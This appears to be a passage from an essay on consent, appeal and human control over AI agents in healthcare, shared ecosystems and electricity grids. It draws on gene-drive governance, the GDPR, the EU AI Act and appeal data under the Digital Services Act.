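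Steering patients toward consent is a greater worry when the same company's software asks for consent and then makes the decision. A surgeon who explains an operation also has an interest in performing it, but she can lose her licence for misleading the patient. As a precaution, the software could ask patients to explain in their own words what they are agreeing to, and refer them to a person if they cannot. An auditor could then read a sample of the answers. The answers would be better evidence of consent than a ticked box, and would reveal patients who believe that a doctor has already checked their prescription.

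### Patients who cannot consent

Doctronic's list of medicines includes donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe for dementia. The eight checks in the system's medical assessment cover allergies, side effects and similar matters, but not whether the patient can consent. Many people with early dementia can still agree to renew a familiar tablet, but others cannot, and a relative may be answering the questions for them. A doctor might notice this on a video call, but a text conversation could look entirely normal.

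When patients lack capacity, doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed 16 studies and found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences in 68 per cent of cases. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient wants.

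Critics objected that predicting a patient's wishes from demographic data treats the patient as a statistic. If 80 per cent of women of a certain age and religion would refuse a ventilator, that doesn't explain why this woman would refuse it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They propose adapting a language model to an individual patient, using material such as the patient's emails, social media posts and earlier treatment decisions. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what the patient would want. They argue that this is feasible and desirable, but do not report a trial.

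Using the patient's own words answers part of the statistical objection, since the prediction can now rest on that person's reasons. But what people write is a poor record of what they value. Someone may joke about preferring death to a nursing home, or complain about hospitals for years and still want every available treatment. Private messages also contain other people's secrets, and the patient's consent alone is not enough to release them. An exhausted, unsure relative may also defer to a confident answer from the model, even if the model is only meant to assist.

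Accuracy is also difficult to establish. Researchers can test a predictor on healthy volunteers, but people often change their minds once they are ill, and an unconscious patient cannot correct a wrong answer. An average can also hide the most important failures. If 80 per cent of patients would want a certain treatment, a program that always answers "treat" is right 80 per cent of the time. That is higher than the surrogates' 68 per cent, even though the program uses no information about individual patients and is wrong about every patient who would have refused.

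Even a perfect prediction of what a patient would choose is not consent. A friend may know for certain that Maria would lend him her car, but she has not lent it to him until she says so. A prediction can guide someone who already has authority to decide for her. Maria could strengthen the prediction's standing by agreeing to the predictor's use while she is well, reading its answers to difficult cases and correcting the ones she rejects. She could also say how much weight it should have if her daughter disagrees. Most patients who arrive unconscious will have done none of this, so a hospital that lets software act on the prediction without a surrogate would have only the prediction as its authority to treat them.

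## Consent to AI action on ecosystems that people share

It is unclear who could decide for a river or a coral reef in the way a relative usually can for an unconscious patient. An AI agent that opens a dam or removes a species also affects everyone who depends on the ecosystem. The usual proposal for such cases is collective consent, given by the affected group as a whole. Few AI agents act on ecosystems yet, so most of the evidence on how to obtain collective consent comes from plans to engineer the climate or release genetically modified animals.

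### Why individual consent fails

Changes to an ecosystem spread, unlike a medical treatment, which acts on one body. When an agent holds back water at a dam, every farm, well and fishery downstream loses that water, and the people there cannot opt out except by moving away. A fisherman asked for consent has no real chance to refuse if the water level will change whatever he answers.

Requiring everyone's agreement would restore each person's power to refuse, but it would also let one person block all the others, as on the power grid. Suppose 10,000 people live along a river, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to a plan. The chance that they all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A veto can also impose a loss on people who never agreed to it, as when one person blocks a plan to send water to a drying wetland and the neighbours lose the wetland.

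Animals and future people cannot answer a request for consent. A dam may operate for a century, so many of the people it affects will be born long after it opens. An animal can avoid a place or show distress, but it cannot understand a proposal.

Consent would be easier to get if only a few people had a right to control the water, since the agent would need consent only from them. But people who share a river often disagree about who has such rights. A family may have fished the same bend for two hundred years without any document to prove it.

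### Robots that kill starfish

Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* attributes about 40 per cent of the Great Barrier Reef's total decline in coral cover to the crown-of-thorns starfish, which eats coral. Divers cull the starfish by injecting them, and researchers at Queensland University of Technology built an underwater robot, COTSbot, to do the same. It finds starfish with a camera and carries enough poison for 200 injections, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*.

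In early trials the researchers watched through the robot's cameras and approved each injection in advance. Later they let the robot work autonomously and only monitored it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef* reports that the robot could recognise the starfish 99.4 per cent of the time. That figure alone does not show how often it would inject something else.

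COTSbot was too big and expensive for wide use, and only an expert could deploy it, so the team developed a smaller successor called RangerBot. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* reports that the university is extending these systems to more general reef monitoring. Culling continues, and the control programme described by the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority covered 220 reefs in 2025–26, but it is unclear whether robots do any of that work.

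*The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* (van Wynsberghe and Donhauser, 2017) distinguishes robots that help scientists study nature from "ecobots", which perform a function in an ecosystem, such as that of a predator. COTSbot is one of its examples. The category also includes much simpler systems. In one experiment, a computer switched on lights over an aquatic ecosystem to stimulate photosynthesis when the water held too little oxygen, and switched them off when it held too much.

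The most important question van Wynsberghe and Donhauser raise about ecobots is whether an ecosystem could come to rely on one. If robots kept starfish numbers low for twenty years and the money then ran out, the next outbreak might spread through a reef that had come to depend on them. They suggest that users might therefore have a duty to maintain such a robot indefinitely. People who agree to a five-year trial may be committing their children to maintaining the robot long after the trial ends.

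They deliberately list issues rather than offer a complete theory, and they assign most duties to designers and users. They raise the issue of informed consent for people whom a monitoring drone might record. But to a community that lives off the reef, a robot that changes which animals live there may matter much more than one that takes photographs.

### The wildness creator

In 2017 the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis imagined an agent that would manage land by itself. *Designing Autonomy*, a review of their paper on the academic blog Inhabiting the Anthropocene, quotes their description of this "wildness creator". The agent would use deep learning, in which a system adjusts itself by training on data, to control machinery that senses and changes the landscape. It would strengthen nonhuman influences "while countering all forms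 of human influence". For example, it might block artificial light, redirect streams or send drones to cull invasive species.

Nobody has built one, and its inventors do not recommend it. Cantrell told the journalist Ed Yong, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the paper was partly tongue-in-cheek. But his team at Harvard was designing prototypes that would use sensors and movable structures to adjust a river's flow and sediment.

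"Wildness" is too vague a goal for such a system. Conservationists might want to protect rare species, keep common ones abundant, preserve a particular mix of species, or maximise what people gain from the land. These aims conflict when one species multiplies and the system must either cull it or leave it alone. In a published reply to the paper, Galaz and Mouazen pointed out that choosing between such goals depends on values.

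Excluding human influence is also a human choice, and a contested one. Aboriginal Australians have shaped landscapes with fire for thousands of years. A system that treated their fires as interference would impose one view of nature on the people who have lived there longest. The ecologist Eric Higgs raised a related objection, telling Yong that conservation succeeds only where people are invested in caring for the land, and that the wildness creator denies them that role.

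Suppose a park agency installs such a system in a valley, and the system closes a track because herders use it to reach their pastures. Rare plants recover, as the agency intended. The herders object to the goal itself, since the system made no mistake that they could blame on a defect or careless testing. The people who chose that goal and gave the system power over the valley could foresee that somebody would lose access, so they must answer to the herders.

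Those people would be making a poor excuse if they said they could no longer change anything because they built the system to resist human influence, including their own. They had control when they designed it. Losing that control is also a reason not to build such a system, because an agency that can explain why the track is closed but cannot reopen it has little to offer the herders.

People asked to consent to the goal would also be agreeing to effects that the system's designers could not foresee. The review suggests that species could evolve in response to the system and even come to manipulate it. For instance, a weed that evolved to resemble a protected plant might escape the weeding machines.

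### Three models of consent

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong examines three models of how people could consent to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. He considers these models mainly as ways to make a decision legitimate.

Under explicit consent, the affected people agree beforehand. This is the most direct source of legitimacy because it makes the decision partly their own. The strongest objection is that people who do not exist yet cannot agree to a decision that will affect them. Consent is also hard to get from existing people, since even scientists may be unable to tell them how likely the various outcomes are.

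Implied consent is inferred from what people do, or from what they have accepted in a similar situation. If residents accept the risk of living below a dam, they may be taken to accept another technology with a similar level of risk. The argument for this model is that behaviour can reveal what people are willing to accept without a vote on every project. But someone has to judge which situations are similar and assume that people's values stay the same between settings. Wong warns that this lets experts decide for everyone else and then describe the result as the public's own choice.

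Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions. In an ideal version, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the people choosing are fully rational and the procedure is fair to everyone. In a non-ideal version, they have roughly the power and resources they have in reality. Hypothetical consent can justify shared rules without asking millions of people, and it can take future people into account.

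The best-known objection to hypothetical consent, raised by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that people who would have agreed have not actually agreed. If the rule is fair, its fairness may justify it, but then consent adds nothing. A defender can answer that asking what each person could accept is a good way to discover unfairness. Hypothetical consent is therefore useful as a test, but passing the test is not permission, just as an accurate prediction of a patient's wishes is not the patient's consent.

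Wong argues that people's preferences among the models depend on their political ideals, and he does not choose a model himself. Someone who thinks citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while a supporter of representative government may be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide. He therefore rejects the inference that a decision is undemocratic whenever people could not vote on it directly. His point is fair, but it offers little to people whose representatives ignore them.

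### An agent that reallocates a river

In this invented example, a river flows through two countries, with 2 million adults living upstream and 6 million downstream. An old treaty gives each country a fixed share of the water and leaves a tenth for a wetland. A joint commission wants to replace the fixed shares with an AI agent that operates the dams and canals and adjusts the shares every hour. In dry years the agent would send less water to upstream farms and more to downstream cities, and the cities would pay the farmers.

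To obtain explicit consent, the commission could hold a referendum. Suppose every adult votes, as follows.

| | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | 20% |
| Downstream | 5.4 million | 0.6 million | 90% |
| Both countries | 5.8 million | 2.2 million | 72.5% |

The plan passes easily if the commission adds the votes together, although four-fifths of the people who would lose water oppose it. Requiring a majority in each country would protect them, but would also let the upstream country block a plan that might save downstream cities in a drought. The vote cannot settle who counts as one group, so somebody has to decide that beforehand. Even a majority upstream would not mean that each farmer there had consented.

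Past water sales do not establish implied consent for the agent to take water from everyone at the market price. Some upstream farmers have sold part of their allocation in dry summers for 20 cents a cubic metre, and the commission could cite those sales to justify having the agent pay everyone that price. But a farmer who sold a tenth of her water for one summer chose the amount and the year. Her sale does not show that she would let the agent take a third of it whenever its forecast changed. It is also no evidence about people who would never sell, such as villagers who use the river in religious ceremonies.

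Hypothetical consent does better on some questions. If people had to choose a rule without knowing which country they would live in, they would almost certainly put drinking water for everyone ahead of irrigation. Their choice between crops and the wetland is much less clear, because reasonable people disagree about how much an unused wetland is worth. The non-ideal version could produce a different rule, because the upstream country controls the dams and a realistic bargain would probably give it more water.

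The commission could program the agent to simulate such a negotiation, but someone would still have to specify the conditions, which largely determine the result. For example, modeling the two countries as equals is a political decision, even when an engineer makes it.

A sensible commission would combine the models. It could ask people with clear individual rights, such as farmers with water contracts, for explicit consent to a buyout. It could ask each parliament to approve the general rules, and use the hypothetical test to look for groups who could not reasonably accept those rules. Wong describes a similar approach of choosing a model to suit the intervention and the political beliefs of the people affected. Its weakness is that people along the same river may hold incompatible beliefs about who should decide.

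### Free, prior and informed consent for gene drives

The closest practical precedent is the engineered gene drive. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, so the gene can spread through a wild population over generations. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress mosquitoes that carry malaria. People living nearby could not opt out, just as they could not opt out of the actions of a river agent.

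*Articulating ‘free, prior and informed consent’ (FPIC) for engineered gene drives* (George, Kuiken and Delborne, 2019) examines whether a right developed to protect Indigenous peoples' land could apply to gene drives. The right originally concerned projects that threatened to remove communities from their territory. "Free" means without coercion or manipulation, and "prior" means before the activity begins. "Informed" means that the community receives accessible information about the project, including its purpose, size, duration, location and reversibility. Consent follows a consultation in which the community takes part as an equal.

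They add that a community also needs to hear about the alternatives, including doing nothing. More broadly, they propose that communities help design a technology rather than only approve it at the end. One project near Martha's Vineyard, an island in Massachusetts, planned to release genetically engineered mice to reduce Lyme disease. Local people identified possible ecological effects that the researchers had missed, and the project chose a method without a gene drive. This success may be harder to repeat elsewhere, because the islanders were closer to the researchers in wealth and culture than communities in such projects usually are.

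In 2018 the members of the main United Nations treaty on biodiversity adopted a decision on such releases, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*. It calls on governments to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. It also includes a condition about consent, but the wording leaves governments several ways around it:

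- The condition applies "where appropriate", so a government may conclude that consent is unnecessary.
- Governments may use one of three standards, and the third, "approval and involvement", does not mention consent.
- Consent must be "sought or obtained", so a government might ask, receive a refusal and still claim to have complied.
- National circumstances and legislation determine how the condition applies.

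Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that campaigners had wanted a moratorium but welcomed the decision as a landmark. The critic Zahra Moloo (2018) wrote that it requires organisations to obtain free, prior and informed consent, but the text is weaker than that. George and colleagues note that such consent becomes enforceable only once countries write it into their own laws. The convention's members followed the 2018 decision with another on synthetic biology in 2024.

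### Who may speak for a community

World Health Organization guidance on genetically modified mosquitoes separates three levels of permission, which Jerome Amir Singh (2019) lists in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* as individual consent where relevant, community authorisation, and government approval. Researchers do not need individual consent from people merely because they live near a release. They do need permission from the head of a household to place traps in a home, and from each person whose blood they test.

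The reasoning is that a release does not intervene directly or deliberately on the residents. This is doubtful if the release is meant to stop those same residents from catching malaria. Many people also reject the conclusion. When a company proposed releasing modified mosquitoes in Florida in 2016, residents put "no consent" signs on their lawns. Relying on the head of the household is also worrying, because a husband's agreement may hide his wife's objection.

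The same problem exists for whole communities. George and colleagues consider it respectful to begin with existing leaders, but warn against letting them become permanent gatekeepers. A chief might welcome a river agent because his fields will receive more water, while the women who collect reeds from the wetland are never invited to the meeting. Researchers can consult less powerful members separately, but if they do this carelessly, they may undermine the institutions they meant to respect.

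Consultation can also be a formality. Critics have called the consent process a "bureaucratic trap" that companies use to legitimise taking land, and George and colleagues report cases in which communities could negotiate but not refuse. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* reports that participants chose the term "community agreement" over "consent", because "consent" suggests individual rights and because the project concerned, Target Malaria, was not working in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples. The new term avoids confusion with medical consent, but Target Malaria helped to organise the workshop and needs such agreements for its research. The choice of term matters less to the villagers than whether the project would stop if they said no.

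### The nation state as the level of permission

In *Ethical Analyses Concerning the Development and Use of Gene Drive Modified Mosquitoes*, the philosopher Aaron Roberts (2022) compares individuals, local communities, nation states and international institutions as possible sources of permission for a release. He concludes that the decision belongs most appropriately with the nation state, with some caveats, including one about how far the gene drive is likely to spread.

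There are good reasons for this view. One village cannot consent on behalf of the next, although the mosquitoes will reach both. Voters can remove a government, and a government can consult all its regions, pay compensation and enforce conditions. International bodies have little power to do these things. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* explains that the biodiversity treaties apply only to member states that have put them into national law.

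The most serious objection to making national governments the final authority is that Indigenous peoples sought a right to consent largely because governments had taken their land or allowed companies to take it. That arrangement would remove the protection where it is needed most. Indigenous organisations take part in the biodiversity negotiations only as observers, according to *A Culturally Grounded Method for Dialogue Between Indigenous Peoples and Researchers*, so they cannot rely on a vote there either. A national decision would be easier to defend if the law also let a community refuse an intervention on its own territory.

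If mosquitoes or river water will cross a border, one country's permission does not bind the other. Both governments would have to agree to the river agent, and whichever operated it would owe the other some care about its effects. If a gene drive could spread across a continent, the first country to approve it might in practice decide for the rest.

### One intervention or an agent that chooses the next one

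Before releasing a gene drive, researchers can tell a community which gene they have changed, which species carries it and where they will begin, even if they cannot predict every ecological effect. The river commission can describe its agent's goal and permissions, but not which canals the agent will fill in three years. Much of the information the community needs to give informed consent does not exist when it is asked.

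Suppose the villagers along the river agree to let the agent manage it because this will reduce spring flooding. In its third year, the agent finds that it can protect a city more cheaply by flooding a meadow where the villagers graze cattle. Their earlier agreement does not imply that they consented to losing the meadow.

Medical researchers face a similar problem with stored tissue samples, which they may use in studies that nobody has planned yet. Some ask for "broad consent", meaning agreement to a system for governing future research, though Wong notes that people dispute whether this is genuine consent. For the river, broad consent would mean agreeing to the body that sets the agent's limits rather than to each action. That is reasonable for routine changes, because an agent that adjusts the shares every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year, more than any village could discuss.

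The limits must cover gradual change as well as single actions. If the agent may reduce a district's share of water by up to 2 per cent a year, each reduction looks harmless, but twenty years of maximum reductions would take about a third of the district's water (0.98^20 is about 0.67). The commission could set a minimum share and ask for the district's consent again before going below it. It could also require new consent for any new kind of intervention, such as flooding farmland or removing a species.

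Indigenous research ethics offers some support for asking a community for consent more than once. *Principles for ethical research in the Himalayas* treats free, prior and informed consent as a continuous process rather than one signature. But repeated requests can wear people down, as happens with users who keep being asked to approve an agent's actions, so a community should be asked rarely and only about changes that matter.

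People who withdraw their consent cannot easily recall a gene drive once it has spread, but they can switch off a river agent. By then, birds may be nesting in a marsh that exists only because the agent floods it each spring. Before the community agrees, it should therefore know how the operator would withdraw the agent and who would pay to keep the marsh wet.

### Guardians for nature and future people

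In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed that guardians represent forests and rivers in court, as they already represent people who lack legal capacity. He thought nature's needs were often easy to recognise. Dry soil and yellowing grass, for example, are good evidence that a lawn needs water.

The law that made the Whanganui River a legal person gave it two guardians to act on its behalf, one nominated by the government and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Some countries also have representatives for future people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' plans and recommend changes but cannot block a project.

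A guardian for the wetland could considerably improve the river commission's decisions, because the wetland, unlike the farmers and cities, has no one to argue for it. A guardian with access to the agent's records could notice that the wetland was shrinking, and with the power to refuse consent could stop the agent from drying it out. To be useful, the guardian would need to be independent of the commission and have money to hire experts. The agent should not fill the role, because it would be approving its own actions.

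Guardianship for future people also faces what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large water project changes where people live and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. The valley's residents in 150 years may owe their existence to the project, so it is hard to claim that it made them worse off. A guardian can avoid some of this difficulty by protecting what whoever lives there will need, such as clean groundwater, without asking how particular individuals would have fared.

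The guardian's approval is still not consent. A person who consents gives up some of her own protection, and may do so for a foolish reason or for none. A guardian must instead judge what is good for the river, and she fails in her duty if she approves a harmful plan as a favour to a friend. Somebody must therefore be able to challenge her decision, especially since the river, unlike a child whose parents agreed to an operation, can never question it later.

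A river guardian's approval cannot replace the consent of the people who live along the river. For the Whanganui tribes, the river is an ancestor and part of who they are, so a guardian they nominate may express their view as well as protect the water. Even so, a tribe could oppose a project that both guardians considered good for the river.

A guardian's decision also depends on what she is appointed to protect. A guardian for the Great Barrier Reef might well approve a robot that kills crown-of-thorns starfish during an outbreak, but a guardian for the starfish, which are native to the reef, would refuse. People have to choose which guardian to appoint, and the starfish can't consent to that choice either.

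## Refusing, appealing and stopping an agent's decisions

The patients at the dialysis clinic had no say before the grid agent cut off their power, and no workable procedure could have given each of them a veto. Their personal autonomy therefore depends on whether, once the agent is running, they can refuse its decisions, demand an explanation and a review, or get somebody to stop it. Political philosophers have given two reasons why a grid company should offer these options even if the agent does better than its staff did, one about understanding and one about power.

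### Decisions that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that a public body may rightfully impose decisions on people only if they can participate in the process and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens the decisions' legitimacy.

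Danaher's example is a type of Amazon warehouse in which software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space. Workers know the system is meant to be efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions. He fears that adopting convenient systems one by one could make public decisions similarly dependent on software.

Danaher thinks people must understand a system well enough to examine and criticise the factors behind its decisions. They don't need to grasp every detail, but knowing its general purpose is not enough. For the grid, residents would need to know not only that the agent is meant to keep the network stable but also, for example, whether it counts the people in each district who depend on electricity for their health. Danaher names three obstacles to even this much understanding: trade secrecy, machine learning that its own programmers cannot interpret,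 and algorithms built on top of other algorithms.

A sceptic can reply that hardly any residents understood how human engineers ran the grid either. Danaher admits that people already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise to overcome if possible, and he expects algorithms to widen the gap between experts and the public.

### Power that nobody checks

The other argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political thought unrelated to the American party. Pettit, its best-known modern defender, holds that people are unfree when somebody dominates them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes his 1997 definition of domination as "a power of interference on an arbitrary basis". The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could start interfering whenever he liked.

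Suppose the grid agent spares the clinic for ten years, but nobody outside the company could have made it do so. The patients depended on the company's goodwill throughout. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that even AI systems that seem innocent can dominate citizens, because basic liberties increasingly depend on them.

*Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, which examines ride-hailing and food delivery, argues that owners and managers dominate workers through algorithms. This avoids saying that software itself dominates anyone, which may sound odd because software has no will to impose. The same analysis fits the grid, where the company holds the power and exercises it through the agent.

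Danaher's concern and the republican one require different remedies. A clear explanation of how the agent chooses districts would largely satisfy Danaher's demand for comprehension, but patients who fully understood the choice and could do nothing about it would still be dominated. A regulator with the power to overrule the company would reduce that domination, even if nobody could explain the model to the patients.

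Automation can reduce domination. A clerk who decides on a whim which households to reconnect first has arbitrary power over them, and software that applies a published rule removes that power. An agent that chooses its own means helps less, because nobody has published a rule for what it will do.

### Whether good results are enough

Danaher judges a procedure by both its results and its own merits. He argues that philosophers who consider only results might have to accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and that ignoring results could justify a respectful process that leads to disaster. He concedes that smart grids make better use of renewable energy and that software can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated decisions could be less biased than officials', though he notes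 that programmers can build their own biases into the code. *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, a reply to Danaher, likewise holds that governments have good reasons to rely on algorithms despite the threat to justice.

In a grid emergency, when there is no time to consult anyone, the argument from results is very strong. But it justifies leaving the choice of who loses power to software only for those seconds. Whether a dialysis clinic should keep its supply ahead of a steelworks is a question of values, and officials have months to answer it beforehand.

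Under a 2017 EU regulation on electricity emergencies, transmission grid operators submit their list of high-priority users, or the principles for choosing them, for official approval. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, could likewise approve a public ranking of users that an agent has to follow, and revise it every few years. Residents can understand a ranking without understanding the agent's underlying model, and can vote against the people who approved it. This democratic authorisation is weakest for small groups. A few hundred dialysis patients cannot win an election, so they also need rights that a majority cannot vote away.

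### The right to refuse an automated decision

The best-known right of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, using their personal data, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Danaher describes a forerunner from 1995 that already let people contract out of the protection. Article 22 has three exceptions:

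- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their own point of view and demand that a human intervene.

How well the consent exception protects people depends on what they can get if they refuse. If an electricity supplier uses software to decide who may pay in instalments, and denies instalments to anyone who doesn't agree to its use, a customer who is behind on her bills will consent. She could argue that her consent was invalid because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, but she would have to do so after the supplier had turned her down.

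Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened Article 22. In one of them, *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a loan based on a score calculated by a German credit agency. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, and that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never invokes it. A company therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. The same reasoning would probably apply if a grid agent recommended which households to disconnect for unpaid bills and staff almost always agreed.

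In the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

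The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now use software alone to make most significant decisions, provided they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The change replaces a right to refuse beforehand with a right to object afterwards, which matters much more to someone whose heating goes off in January than to a loan applicant who gets a human review the next day.

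The EU may also change its rule, Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft from the member states had dropped this change. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, makes the opposite complaint about the member states' approach. He writes that they are trimming the binding articles and expanding the explanatory recitals, which gives regulators more room for the strict readings that made reform necessary. The amendments were still before the Council and the European Parliament on 16 July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*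 (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until both adopt a change.

None of this would have helped the patients, because Article 22 covers decisions about individuals based on their personal data, and the agent used data about power lines when it cut off a district.

### Explanation and human review

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closer, because it does not depend on personal data and also covers decisions in which a person took part. It applies to decisions based on high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess loan applicants and people claiming public benefits. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

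However, Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply, so it does not require the grid company to give the patients an explanation. Other articles still require the company to arrange human oversight.

The start date is also unclear. The original Act made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* records that amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. These amendments moved the start of the duties for systems covered by Article 86 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date seems not to have moved, but a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. A court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

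An explanation is mainly useful to someone who can take it to a reviewer with the power to change the result. Danaher doubts that human review can do all that people expect of it. A reviewer may be unable to interpret the system, and a judge who relies on technical experts to interpret it hands much of the decision to them. Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to make sense of the algorithms that affect them, but people would then depend on whoever built the assistant. He adds that when people and computers played chess as teams, strong players could do worse because they second-guessed the machine. If people get the best results by deferring to their assistants, they are hardly taking part in the decision.

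These are good objections to expecting a reviewer to reconstruct a model's reasoning, but many appeals don't require that. A clinic missing from the list of protected sites can prove with a single document that it treats patients, and a reviewer can correct the list without knowing anything about neural networks.

### Appeals against online moderation

Appeals against automated decisions have been tried on the largest scale on social media, where platforms use software to help remove posts and suspend accounts. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets users appeal to the platform for free, and the platform may not decide the appeal using software alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body.

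The latest figures, in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026), show that users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. Independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

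The figures show that very many people will use an appeal if it is free and easy to find. Reviewing 165 million appeals at one minute each would take 2.75 million hours, or about 800 full-time staff over two years, so human review seems affordable at this scale. However, judging whether a post is satire may take longer than a minute.

Appeal outcomes do not measure how often platforms are wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 users appeal and 30 win. If everyone with a good case appealed, the platform was wrong 3 per cent of the time. If some of the other 900 users had good cases but did not appeal, it could have been wrong far more often. A high reversal rate is also ambiguous, because it could result from careless first decisions, conscientious review, or both.

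The underlying data are also poor. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 45.3 million complaints that very large platforms decided in the second half of 2025. It reports that 39.1 per cent led to at least a partial reversal, and notes that the platforms report these numbers themselves. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million records of moderation decisions that eight platforms filed for the same half-year. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and half of its records arrived more than a month after the decision.

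Independent review is much less effective when the platform controls the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. The table, based on The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*, shows how it decided about 16,800 of them.

| Basis of the decision | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The centre reviewed the content | Nearly 5,000 | Disagreed with the platform in 74% |
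| The platform did not send the content | 10,000 | Automatic decision for the user |
| The case fell outside the law | 1,950 | Decision for the platform |

The 74 per cent figure therefore applies to fewer than a third of the decisions. Winning by default may also achieve little, because the decisions are not binding and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear how often platforms carry them out. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

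A badly designed form can also make an appeal fail. The European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made this and other commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to comply, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in a German article, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, that the problem of wrongful account suspensions remains unsolved.

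The biggest difference for infrastructure is that a successful appeal can undo less of the harm. A platform can restore a post, although its author may have missed the week when it mattered, but an appeal against a power cut cannot give a patient back the dialysis session that the cut interrupted.

### Who can stop an agent, and how fast

An irreversible harm has to be stopped before or while it happens. The patients cannot stop the grid agent, but several other parties may be able to, each at a different speed. Control-room staff can press the stop button within seconds if they notice the problem. The developer can withdraw the model, perhaps within minutes, if it runs on the developer's own servers. A regulator needs hours or days, and a court may need weeks.

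A person who takes even a few seconds to stop an agent may be too late. If the agent issues one command a second and a controller takes 30 seconds to recognise the problem, the agent will have issued 30 commands before she acts. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders to the stock market while trying to fill 212. The firm took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million.

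Stock exchanges automate their fastest stops. American exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7 per cent. A grid could have a similar limit outside the agent that blocks its commands once the agent has disconnected a certain number of people within a minute. The number is hard to set, because a low limit could block the cuts that save the network in a real emergency.

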